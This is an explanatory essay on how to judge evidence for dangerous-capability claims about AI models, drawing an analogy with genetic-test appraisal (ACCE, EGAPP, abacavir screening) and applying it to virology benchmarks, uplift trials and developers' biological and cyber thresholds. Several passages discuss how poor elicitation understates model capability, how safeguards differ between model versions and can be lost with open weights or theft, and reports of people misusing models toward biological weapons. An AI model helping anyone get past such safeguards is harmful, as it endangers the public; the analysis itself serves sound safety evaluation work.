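# Evidence for dangerous-capability claims about AI, from evaluation score to real risk

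## How genetic tests are appraised, and the same three questions for AI

A dangerous-capability claim is a statement that an AI model can, or cannot, materially help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers all make these claims, and companies rely on them to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. A claim usually starts from an evaluation, which is any structured test of a model. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

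In virology, for example, the best AI models now beat most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of written questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score as 21.1% on the part of the test that needs no images, and Beam, an AI model, is among the top performers. The report cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not whether anyone could carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

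Nobody can tell from the score alone whether anyone is in more danger. To indicate more danger, the score would have to reflect a real ability to help with laboratory work, not just skill at written exams. That ability would also have to make harm more likely, which depends on whether there are people who want to cause the harm, lack this particular help and can manage everything else. If the developer responds by restricting the model, the restriction might lower the risk or just send the same people to a different model. These are three separate questions of fact, and answering one does not answer the next.

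Doctors and health officials faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when companies were bringing genetic tests to market faster than anyone could find out what the results were useful for. Reviewers split the problem into parts, and they often declined to recommend the tests.

### The ACCE framework

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded a project from 2000 to 2004 to find a standard way of reviewing genetic tests. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) calls the result the first publicly available process of its kind. ACCE, as the process is known, is named for its four parts: analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. James Haddow led the core group. According to the group's *Introduction to ACCE*, they built on an approach Nicholas Wald and Howard Cuckle described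 in 1989 for reporting on screening tests, and took some of their vocabulary from a committee that advised the US health secretary.

Analytic validity is how accurately and repeatably a test detects the gene variant it looks for. Laboratories assess this by checking how often the test finds a variant that is there, how often it reports one that is not, and whether the result changes with a different technician or batch of chemicals. Clinical validity is how well the result predicts the disease or outcome. This depends partly on the variant's penetrance, the share of carriers who fall ill. Clinical utility is whether using the test leaves patients better off, once harms and costs are counted. The core group drew the ethical, legal and social questions (stigma, discrimination, privacy, consent, patents) as a slice cutting through the other parts rather than as a further stage, because they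 can come up anywhere.

ACCE is a list of 44 questions. The first seven define the disorder and the setting, because naming the disorder alone is not specific enough. The group's first review, for example, covered cystic fibrosis in prenatal screening. The next ten questions deal with analytic validity, eight with clinical validity, sixteen with clinical utility, and three with ethical and legal issues. Utility gets the most questions because much can go wrong after a correct result. They cover issues such as whether a remedy exists, whether patients can get it, and how follow-up testing affects them.

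Each part needs its own studies because each needs different subjects and a different comparison. To check analytic validity, laboratories need samples with known contents, and ideally several laboratories test the same samples blind. To check clinical validity, researchers have to follow people for long enough to see who gets the disease, and those people have to resemble the ones who will take the test in practice. Small early studies that compare people known to have the disease with people known not to have it can prove a concept, but Teutsch, Bradley and colleagues (2010), in *The Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP™) initiative*, call them insufficient for clinical use. To check clinical utility, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors used the test with patients whose doctors did not.

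A laboratory can perfectly detect a variant that has nothing to do with any disease, and a variant can predict a disease very well even when doctors can do nothing about it. Calonge, Klein and Berg (2014), in *The EGAPP initiative*, give the example of Huntington disease, where testing mostly helps people make decisions about having children and plan for an illness they can't prevent. They also recall that specialists never quite agreed on whether this counted as a benefit. Many geneticists and laboratory scientists thought the information had value in itself, while people with a background in evidence-based medicine thought it had value only if it measurably improved health.

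### Abacavir, a test that passed every stage

Before doctors had a genetic test, about 5 to 8% of patients who took the HIV drug abacavir developed a hypersensitivity reaction within six weeks. They had fever, rash and stomach trouble that got worse with every dose. The symptoms clear up when the patient stops taking the drug, but restarting it later can be fatal, according to the review *Human leukocyte antigen pharmacogenetics in infectious diseases*.

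In 2002 two research groups independently reported that patients who reacted tended to carry a variant of an immune-system gene, HLA-B\*5701 (written HLA-B\*57:01 in newer papers). Other groups confirmed the link. Doctors in Western Australia, Brighton and France stopped prescribing the drug to carriers, and saw fewer suspected reactions than in earlier years.

Mallal, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir*, thought this evidence was not enough. The studies were small and mostly retrospective, doctors had not counted reactions uniformly, and the clinics had compared their patients with earlier patients rather than unscreened patients treated at the same time. So they ran PREDICT-1, a randomised trial with 1,956 HIV patients in 19 countries, none of whom had taken abacavir before. In one group of 980, laboratories tested everyone's blood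 at the start, and carriers did not get the drug. The other 976 patients were eligible for abacavir whatever their genes, and laboratories tested their blood only at the end. Neither patients nor investigators knew who was in which group.

Analytic validity was the least problematic. The trial used two laboratory methods, a DNA probe and direct sequencing, which agreed for every patient except two with a missing result. Of the 1,956 patients, 109 (5.6%) carried the variant.

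The evidence on clinical validity came from the control group, since carriers there took the drug along with everyone else. First the researchers had to decide what counted as a reaction. Fever and rash have many causes, and in earlier blinded trials doctors had diagnosed abacavir hypersensitivity in 2 to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir at all. Mallal and colleagues therefore added a skin test. Six to ten weeks after a suspected reaction, staff put a patch with abacavir on the patient's skin, and an independent committee judged photographs of the result without knowing the patient's genes. With reactions confirmed in this way, the control group looked like this:

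| Control group | Confirmed reaction | No confirmed reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Non-carriers | 0 | 794 | 794 |

The positive predictive value of a test is the share of people with a positive result who turn out to have the outcome, here 23 out of 48, or 47.9%. The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who stay free of the outcome, here 794 out of 794. The test is wrong about roughly half of the people it flags, but it is still very good for its purpose, because a doctor can give abacavir to a non-carrier with little worry, and about 94% of these patients were non-carriers.

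These figures depend on the choice of outcome, even with the same blood samples and laboratory results. If the outcome is the doctors' diagnosis instead of the skin test, the positive predictive value rises to 61.2%. But sensitivity, the share of reactions that the test detects, drops from 100% to 45.5%, because 36 of the 66 patients with a diagnosis were not carriers. Mallal and colleagues suspect that side effects of other HIV drugs explain many of the extra diagnoses.

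Predictive values also depend on how common the outcome is. The standard formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where PPV is the positive predictive value and specificity is the share of people without the outcome who test negative. In PREDICT-1 sensitivity was 100%, specificity 96.9% and the prevalence of confirmed reactions 2.7%, which gives back the 47.9%. Now suppose a test with the same sensitivity and specificity for a reaction one tenth as common. Its positive predictive value would be about 8%, or some eleven false alarms for every true one. Nothing about the laboratory work has changed. This is the usual trouble with predicting rare events, and no amount of extra precision in reading DNA will cure it.

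For the same reason, a predictive value from one population needs checking before anyone applies it to another. About 85% of the patients whom Mallal and colleagues could evaluate were white. The variant is much rarer in Black populations (0 to 0.28%) than in white ones (4 to 7.9%), according to the review *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies*. The review also describes an early study in which the variant predicted reactions poorly among Black participants, but there were only 78 of them. *Parsing interindividual drug variability* reports that a later case–control study, SHAPE, found the variant in every patient, Black or white, whose reaction a skin test had confirmed. The early result may have had more to do with imprecise diagnoses than with ancestry.

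Predictive values can also differ between studies. An earlier cohort in Western Australia gave a positive predictive value of 100% and a negative predictive value of 97%, which *HLA-B\*57:01 allele prevalence in HIV-infected North American subjects* compares with 47.9% and 100% in PREDICT-1. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cohort used a combination of three immune-gene markers. Still, a doctor who had relied on the cohort would have told every patient who tested positive to expect a reaction.

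The trial assessed the remaining question, clinical utility, by comparing its two groups. None of the 802 screened patients had a confirmed reaction, against 23 of 842 (2.7%) in the control group. Doctors diagnosed a reaction in 27 of 803 screened patients (3.4%) and 66 of 847 controls (7.8%). Some patients dropped out before anyone could evaluate them, but even if all of them had reacted, the screened group would still have had a lower reaction rate. GlaxoSmithKline, the drug's maker, paid for the trial, and Mallal owned a company that had applied for a patent on the test. The blinding and the independent committee give some protection against bias from these interests, and the difference between 0 and 23 confirmed reactions is hard to dismiss.

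By the trial's estimate, testing 100 people prevents about four diagnoses of hypersensitivity but also denies the drug to two people who would have tolerated it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what other drugs those two could take. *The Importance of Patient-Specific Factors for Hepatic Drug Response and Toxicity* notes that most analyses found the test cost-effective, but that this conclusion could change with the price of the test and the quality of the alternatives.

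US care guidelines added the test in 2008, according to *HLA-B\*57:01 screening and hypersensitivity reaction to abacavir between 1999 and 2016* (Mounzer, Hsu and colleagues, 2019). *First large, multicenter, open-label study utilizing HLA-B\*5701 screening for abacavir hypersensitivity* (2008) reports that doctors suspected a reaction in fewer than 1% of patients in a racially diverse North American study, well below the 3.4% in PREDICT-1. One likely reason is that these doctors knew the test results, and a doctor who knows that a patient does not carry the variant is less inclined to blame abacavir for a rash. Mallal and colleagues had pointed out that their blinded trial could not capture this benefit of knowing the result.

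### Antidepressants, a test that stopped partway

In 2004 the CDC followed ACCE with a programme called Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP). ACCE had supplied the questions, and EGAPP's independent panel of experts, the EGAPP Working Group, had to grade the evidence and turn it into advice for doctors. The panel published its first recommendation in December 2007.

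Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are the usual first drugs for depression. They take two to four weeks to work, only 50 to 60% of patients improve, and 12 to 15% stop taking them because of side effects. Doctors mostly find the right drug and dose by trial and error. A family of liver enzymes called cytochrome P450 (CYP450) breaks the drugs down, and people inherit faster or slower versions of these enzymes. A slow metaboliser might build up too much of the drug at an ordinary dose, and a very fast one might never get enough. This suggested that a gene test before treatment could spare patients weeks of failed attempts.

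The tests performed well in the laboratory. They detected between 94 and 100% of the common variants present and gave no false positives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared a chip for this purpose. It had examined the chip's technical performance at length and its clinical validity to a limited extent, but had not examined its clinical utility. A doctor who heard that the chip had FDA clearance could easily have assumed that the review had covered more.

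The panel then looked at clinical validity. When researchers gave healthy volunteers a single dose of an SSRI, slow metabolisers cleared the drug more slowly, as the theory predicted. Eleven other studies measured blood levels in patients who took the drugs every day, and only some found a difference between slow and normal metabolisers. Only five studies looked at whether patients' genes were linked to their response to treatment. Three found no link. The other two found that very fast metabolisers were more common among patients who had not responded than in the general population, but neither study had its own comparison group. The results on side effects were just as mixed.

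The panel found no studies of the test's clinical utility, either on whether doctors prescribed differently once they had the result or on how patients fared when the test guided their treatment. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against the test, and it discouraged doctors from using the test until further trials were complete. The panel had no evidence that the test did harm, but it thought harm was possible, for instance if doctors chose a less effective treatment because of the result.

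Calonge and colleagues were harsher in retrospect. People had assumed that because the genes affected drug metabolism, testing for them would help to manage patients. In their view, one could have said that the evidence of clinical validity was too thin even to justify a trial of utility. The weak point was inferring a depressed patient's recovery over several weeks from a healthy volunteer's blood after one dose. People may not have asked for the data because the mechanism was plausible.

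By 2018, gene tests for choosing antidepressants combined many variants, but a workgroup of the American Psychiatric Association found that year that there was still too little evidence to support their widespread use. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that at least 35 US companies were nevertheless selling such tests by 2020.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Reviewers had different kinds of evidence in the two cases. Evidence is direct when one body of research connects the use of a test with the final health outcome. PREDICT-1 provided direct evidence by comparing the number of reactions in patients who were screened with the number in patients who were not. Evidence is indirect when reviewers have to link two or more bodies of research, such as one on laboratory accuracy, one on prediction and one on treatment.

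Good direct evidence that patients do better when doctors use a test also shows that the test measures something and that what it measures matters, so a reviewer doesn't have to examine those questions separately. The National Academies make this point, and add that the EGAPP panel seldom had such evidence. For most tests the panel had to build a chain of evidence, and its reviewers wrote a question for each link. The systematic review behind the antidepressant verdict, *Review of evidence for genetic testing for CYP450 polymorphisms* (2007), worked through five such questions.

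A chain of evidence can fail even when every link has some research behind it, if the results for one link don't apply to the next. For example, results from single-dose studies in healthy volunteers don't carry over to long-term patients. A chain can also fail at its last link. Teutsch and colleagues imagine a test that accurately predicts a serious drug reaction that doctors already catch and treat in ordinary care. Because the test might add nothing, they would call the evidence insufficient without a study of what it adds.

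A real example is gene-activity testing of breast tumours, which doctors used to find women who could safely skip chemotherapy. The panel accepted that the tests had clinical validity. But some women judged unlikely to benefit from chemotherapy would lose a treatment that could have extended their lives. The panel could not weigh that loss against the side effects that other women avoided, so it did not recommend the tests, even though they were already in common use.

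### Starting in the middle

At first EGAPP commissioned full reviews that covered every part of ACCE. *Improving the efficiency and relevance of evidence-based recommendations* (Veenstra, Piper and colleagues, 2013) reports that the panel had spent a lot of time and money on these reviews for tests that turned out to predict nothing, or that no doctor could act on. By then the panel had issued eight recommendations: two in favor of a test, one against, and five that found insufficient evidence.

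So they changed the order. A staff member now spent about a day looking for studies of clinical validity, and if fewer than two turned up, the panel could set the test aside as not currently reviewable. If the test went forward, reviewers examined clinical validity first, because a test that predicts nothing needs no further review. If it predicted something, they sketched best-case and worst-case scenarios to see whether it could plausibly help patients before fully reviewing the laboratory evidence and clinical utility.

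The new order was also practical. Researchers publish studies of prediction far more often than studies of laboratory accuracy, which companies tend to keep private. A test that cannot detect its target variant will not predict disease either, so good evidence of clinical validity is also some evidence of analytic validity.

The shortcut is risky. Calonge and colleagues admit that the panel often had to assume a test was accurate, and they cite the case at Duke University, where researchers ran clinical trials based on flawed research, with consequences for patients. Veenstra and colleagues still required the laboratory review for any test that passed the check on prediction.

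### The three questions for AI

The same three questions apply to AI if a benchmark replaces the genetic test, a dangerous capability replaces the gene variant, and serious harm replaces the disease. The analogy is limited, most obviously because researchers cannot recruit a large group of would-be attackers and track what they do.

The first link is between score and capability. It depends on whether a high mark on a virology test means that the model can help a person at a laboratory bench, and whether the mark would be the same next week with differently worded questions. Repeatability is only a first step towards establishing capability, and it does not show whether harm would follow. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), for example, a judge scored plans for nineteen rheumatology cases twice, and the two rounds agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement).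 The study left for later stages the question of whether the scores tracked the quality of care or any later harm.

The second link runs from capability to harm, where the idea of penetrance is useful. In PREDICT-1, 25 carriers in the control group took abacavir and had no confirmed reaction. Similarly, a model may be fully able to help with an attack that nobody attempts, or that fails for reasons the model cannot fix. Setting matters as much as it did for cystic fibrosis. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim about an AI system. The paper also warns that a developer's evidence of general capability does not show how the system will perform in somebody else's workplace, where conditions may differ from the test's.

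The third link is between the response and reduced risk. A developer who restricts a model, like a doctor who withholds abacavir, may prevent some harm but also denies some people something that would have helped them. For a biology model, those people include vaccine researchers. As with genetic tests, ethical and legal questions arise at all three links, for example when a company has to decide whose identity to check before granting access.

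Direct evidence for the whole chain would have to show that restricting a model led to fewer attacks. No trial can test this for rare catastrophes, so most of the case has to rest on indirect evidence, with separate evidence for each row below.

| Genetic test | Question about abacavir screening | AI model | Question about a virology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic validity | Does the laboratory detect the variant correctly? | First link: score to capability | Can the model really help with laboratory work? |
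| Clinical validity | Do carriers react to the drug? | Second link: capability to harm | Does that help make an attack more likely or more damaging? |
| Clinical utility | Do patients do better when doctors test first? | Third link: response to reduced risk | Does restricting the model reduce the harm, and at what cost? |

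## Writing the claim so that it can be tested

Reviewers who follow ACCE name the disorder, the test and the setting before they look at any evidence. People who make claims about dangerous AI often skip this step. For example, someone who believes the claim "the model could help a novice make a bioweapon" and someone who doesn't could both feel vindicated by the same experiment, because they haven't agreed on who counts as a novice, how much help is enough, or what the novice could have done with a search engine.

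Even "the model" is ambiguous. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos. A claim about how much the model would help a member of the public could therefore be true of only one of them.

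The claim also needs a comparator. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as what a person can do with a model beyond what conventional tools already allow. They measure it as a ratio:

U = performance with the AI model ÷ performance without it

The people working without the model should still have search engines and other ordinary tools, or the uplift will look bigger than it is. If none of them succeed, the ratio of the two groups' success rates is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning in itself. A claim should give the success rates as well as the ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

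Here is the vague claim about the novice, rewritten so that someone could test it:

| What to state | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Claude Mythos 5.2, with its biology safeguards switched off |
| User and skill | People with an undergraduate science degree and no experience of laboratory virology |
| Comparator | Similar people with the internet but no AI model |
| Task | Make a specified, relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including buying the equipment |
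| Outcome | At least 10% succeed, and the success rate is at least five times that of the comparison group |
| Time period | Three months, with $50,000 per person |
| Decision | If the claim is true, the developer offers help with laboratory virology only to users it has vetted |

The task, budget and deadline come from a trial that the blog Planned Obsolescence proposed as a gold standard. The fivefold ratio is Vaccaro and colleagues' example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The 10% is arbitrary, but someone has to choose the number before the trial, or people will choose it afterwards to suit the result.

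### From the task to a threat model

The rewritten claim covers only the first link, from score to capability. The virus is harmless and nobody in the trial wants to hurt anyone. To connect the task to harm, researchers need a threat model, which is a description of who would cause the harm, with what resources, through which steps, and with what result.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the forum's members, the large AI developers, build threat models for cyberattacks. They typically start with the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, and study past attacks of that kind. They list the steps an attacker has to complete and the skills and tools each step requires. Then they look for the steps where attackers tend to get stuck.

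The bottlenecks determine which evaluations are worth running. If criminals can already trick employees into giving up passwords but can't move through a company's network afterwards, a model that writes better phishing emails adds little risk. Similarly, a written virology test is informative about risk only if lack of knowledge is one of the things stopping people.

### What the developers' thresholds cover

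A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon.

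Anthropic spells out CB-2 in more detail. The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The task is to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, which would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if Anthropic compared each model with the previous one, every step might look small and no model would ever cross the threshold.

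CB-1 has no stated comparator, and Anthropic does not define "significantly". The same problem runs through the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026. Amazon's is among the more specific: it covers a moderately skilled attacker and help beyond what other public research or tools provide. The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two other leading developers, are harder to compare with each other or with Anthropic's:

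| Threshold | First link: score to capability | Second link: capability to harm | Third link: response to reduced risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Names the user and the task, but no comparator | Gives the scale of damage, but not how many people would try | Left to the safeguards listed beside it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Names the user, task and comparator, but no success rate | Gives the scale of damage, but not how many teams would try | Left to the safeguards listed beside it |
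| OpenAI, "High" cyber | Automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Names no attacker and no amount of damage | Not in the wording |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, with no user or task | Requires additional expected harm at severe scale | Not in the wording |

OpenAI's threshold is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can run a model against a well-defended practice network and see what happens, but it is also the least informative about harm. Google DeepMind's threshold is about harm, but an evaluation alone can't show that a model has crossed it, because someone would first have to estimate how many attacks the model would add and how much damage they would do.

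None of the thresholds can establish the third link, since a promise to add safeguards is not evidence that they work. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic goes further and asks developers for a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is a claim about reduced risk. It doesn't commit unconditionally to meeting that standard itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it commits to keeping at least its existing filters, access controls and security measures, whatever its competitors do.

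### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence from the system card, the document that comes with a model's release. Anthropic had given people 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help, in a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

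Graders estimated that reproducing the results without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model did poorly at identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what number would have changed it. Anthropic has not given one, and it admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether 30 working days would have been enough, only that 15 was not. Graders also estimated the 15 days rather than having a second team attempt the work without the model.

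The decision on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, shows that expert judgement can outweigh a high test score. In one automated test, models had to predict and design the behaviour of unfamiliar RNA sequences, and Mythos 5.1 did better than three quarters of the 57 specialists who had taken it. Anthropic nevertheless decided against CB-2, mainly because experts who worked with the model found that it had few original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out this dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

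A model below CB-2 can still give an attacker real help. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it put the model below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It placed broader restrictions on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on its weaker models, though it had not declared that either had crossed CB-2. This was probably sensible, but it means that a model's restrictions depend less on the official verdict than they seem to.

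The verdict also depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, saying it wanted the threshold to follow the threat model more closely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and excludes other methods. For instance, a model might make trial and error so easy that a team no longer needs a world-leading specialist's judgement. A more exactly worded threshold is easier to test but may leave more out.

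### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Researchers need only one convincing demonstration under realistic conditions to show that a model is dangerous, but to show that it is safe, they have to argue that no likely attacker could get dangerous help from it with any prompts or tools.

For a while, developers had an easy way to argue that a model lacked a dangerous capability. If it couldn't answer written questions about virology, it was unlikely to be able to guide anyone through the laboratory work. Passing such a test was much weaker evidence that it could. Planned Obsolescence describes a series of ever harder tests, from olympiad questions to troubleshooting failed experiments, and finds the same asymmetry in each. A model that can diagnose an expert's failed experiment may still be useless to a beginner who contaminates the pipette and doesn't know what to ask.

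A negative result on the abacavir test was also more informative than a positive one, and most patients tested negative. But nearly all of the best AI models now test "positive". Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 0.221 for the experts, so the test no longer provides reassurance about leading models.

The blog warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every test built by then, while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify burdensome measures. That is roughly what happened with CB-1. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people with basic science training. More than a year later, Anthropic still found it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 passed CB-1, and treated the model as if it did.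 "We cannot rule it out" is a reasonable basis for caution, but it is a statement about the evidence and does not establish that the model gives dangerous help.

The gold-standard trial might establish the claim. Participants would work in something like a garage laboratory, with a large reward for success, and would have to find the method and get past suppliers' customer checks on their own. Even then, the blog leaves open whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%. Researchers have since tested novices in a real laboratory, but on a narrower set of tasks.

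A trial that finds no statistically significant effect does not automatically support a claim of safety. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 0.5 to 8. The result is not significant because the interval includes 1, which means no uplift, but the interval also includes an eightfold uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers set a bound in advance and must show that the effect lies within it. With a bound of 5, an interval from 0.7 to 2 would support the claim of safety, but the interval from 0.5 to 8 would not. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size that matters.

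### Two premises behind a claim of safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, identify two premises that developers often rely on when they argue that a model is safe. One is that if a model does badly on a test of a dangerous capability, people probably can't get that capability from it.

This depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the first test had greatly understated what it could do. (Planned Obsolescence gives the change as 2% to 71%, but the 2% is an older model's score, so this overstates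 the improvement.)

For misuse, the premise can still hold if evaluators are better than attackers at getting the most out of a model. Evaluators often have an advantage, such as access to a version that doesn't refuse requests. They lose most of that advantage if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, or if someone steals it.

Anthropic's own tests show how hard this is even with full access. The experts who found the weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 mostly used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, which modestly lowered its confidence in the verdict. Teams testing Mythos 5.2 had trouble with the software around the model, and attackers with better software might get more out of the model.

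The second premise is that a milder form of a dangerous capability will appear first, early enough for a developer to see it and act. Barnett and Thiergart object that the time between the milder and dangerous forms could be shorter than the time between evaluations. Both forms could also appear at once, for example after a breakthrough in training or elicitation.

So far the biology results have mostly risen gradually. Anthropic could not rule out CB-1 for Opus 4, found CB-2 a closer call with Mythos 5, and saw modest gains after that. This is some evidence for the premise. But Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses, and doubts that Anthropic's methods will catch the change in advance. If the way around them is a better method of using models, as in the cybersecurity test, it could work on models already on sale.

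### Novices or experts

People also disagree about whose uplift matters most. Most cyber thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and largely leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that these groups may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms, though it accepts that they could do the most harm.

The main argument for concentrating on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. That rate gives 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. With these made-up numbers, experts would account for more of the added risk only if a model raised an expert's chance of success by more than 1,500 times as much as it raised a novice's.

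Experts will probably benefit from a new model sooner than novices, whose chance of success may stay close to zero even with help. Experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may therefore act too late.

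Intent may also be more common in one group than the other. People with graduate training in science worked on weapons for Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. But states can already hire experts, so a model may add less to what they can do.

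Recent cases of misuse also involve people with training, though it is unclear how far they got. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes scientific researchers who used the company's models to develop biological weapons. WDBO's more cautious account of the same Anthropic report describes unnamed actors who attempted research that could have led to such weapons.

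Novices and experts need separate claims, because a result for one group does not carry over to the other. Anthropic's thresholds partly separate them, with CB-1 for people with basic training and CB-2 for well-resourced teams. But a model could give a lone postdoctoral researcher the one skill they lack to make a known weapon, even if its instructions are too unreliable for an undergraduate to follow. That model would cross neither threshold, although the researcher resembles known attackers more than the undergraduate does.

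## Checking that the score measures the capability

Once a claim is specific enough to test, evaluators can check its first step, from score to capability. Nobody has a set of AI models whose usefulness in laboratory work is already known, so evaluators can't check their tests the way laboratories do, with samples of known contents. Instead, they have to rule out the ways a score can be misleading, one by one.

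For example, SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test from problems that virologists had faced in their own laboratories. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

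OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8%. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, and o3 outscored 94% of them on the same questions.

### How far chance could move the score

A test is a sample of the questions its authors could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual 95% interval for a score is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

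where p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. For o3, p is 0.438 and n is 322, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.0276, or 5.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from 38.4% to 49.2%. The experts' average is far below that, so o3's lead is unlikely to be luck with the questions.

Chance affects scores more on smaller tests. A newer version of the test, from July 2026, has 279 questions, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses only the 107 that need no image. Beam got 52% of them right, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.5% to 61.5%. The best of the 13 models in the comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, which is inside that range. Comparing the two models question by question could detect a smaller difference, because they answered the same questions, but it requires their individual answers.

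Each model took the 107-question test three times, which makes 321 answers per model. The margin of error is still 9.5 points, based on 107 questions, because repeating a question averages out the model's own variability but doesn't show how the model would do on questions the test left out. Putting 321 into the formula would wrongly shrink the margin to 5.5 points.

Related questions cause a similar problem. World-Class Biology, another SecureBio benchmark, has 96 questions, but they belong to 46 research scenarios with up to six questions each. A model that misunderstands a scenario may get all its questions wrong. The standard correction divides the number of questions by

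1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of questions per scenario, here about 2.1, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a scenario. If ρ is 0, the 96 questions count in full, and the margin on Beam's score of 37.9% is 9.7 points. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 62 independent questions and the margin is 12.1 points. If a model always gets a whole scenario right or wrong, they are worth 46, and the margin is 14 points. Even then Beam is clearly above the 14% that the report gives as a reference for biologists with PhDs. But no value of ρ would make its 0.3-point deficit to the next model meaningful.

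### Repeating and rewording the questions

A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Evaluators summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, or pass^k, which requires all k to be right.

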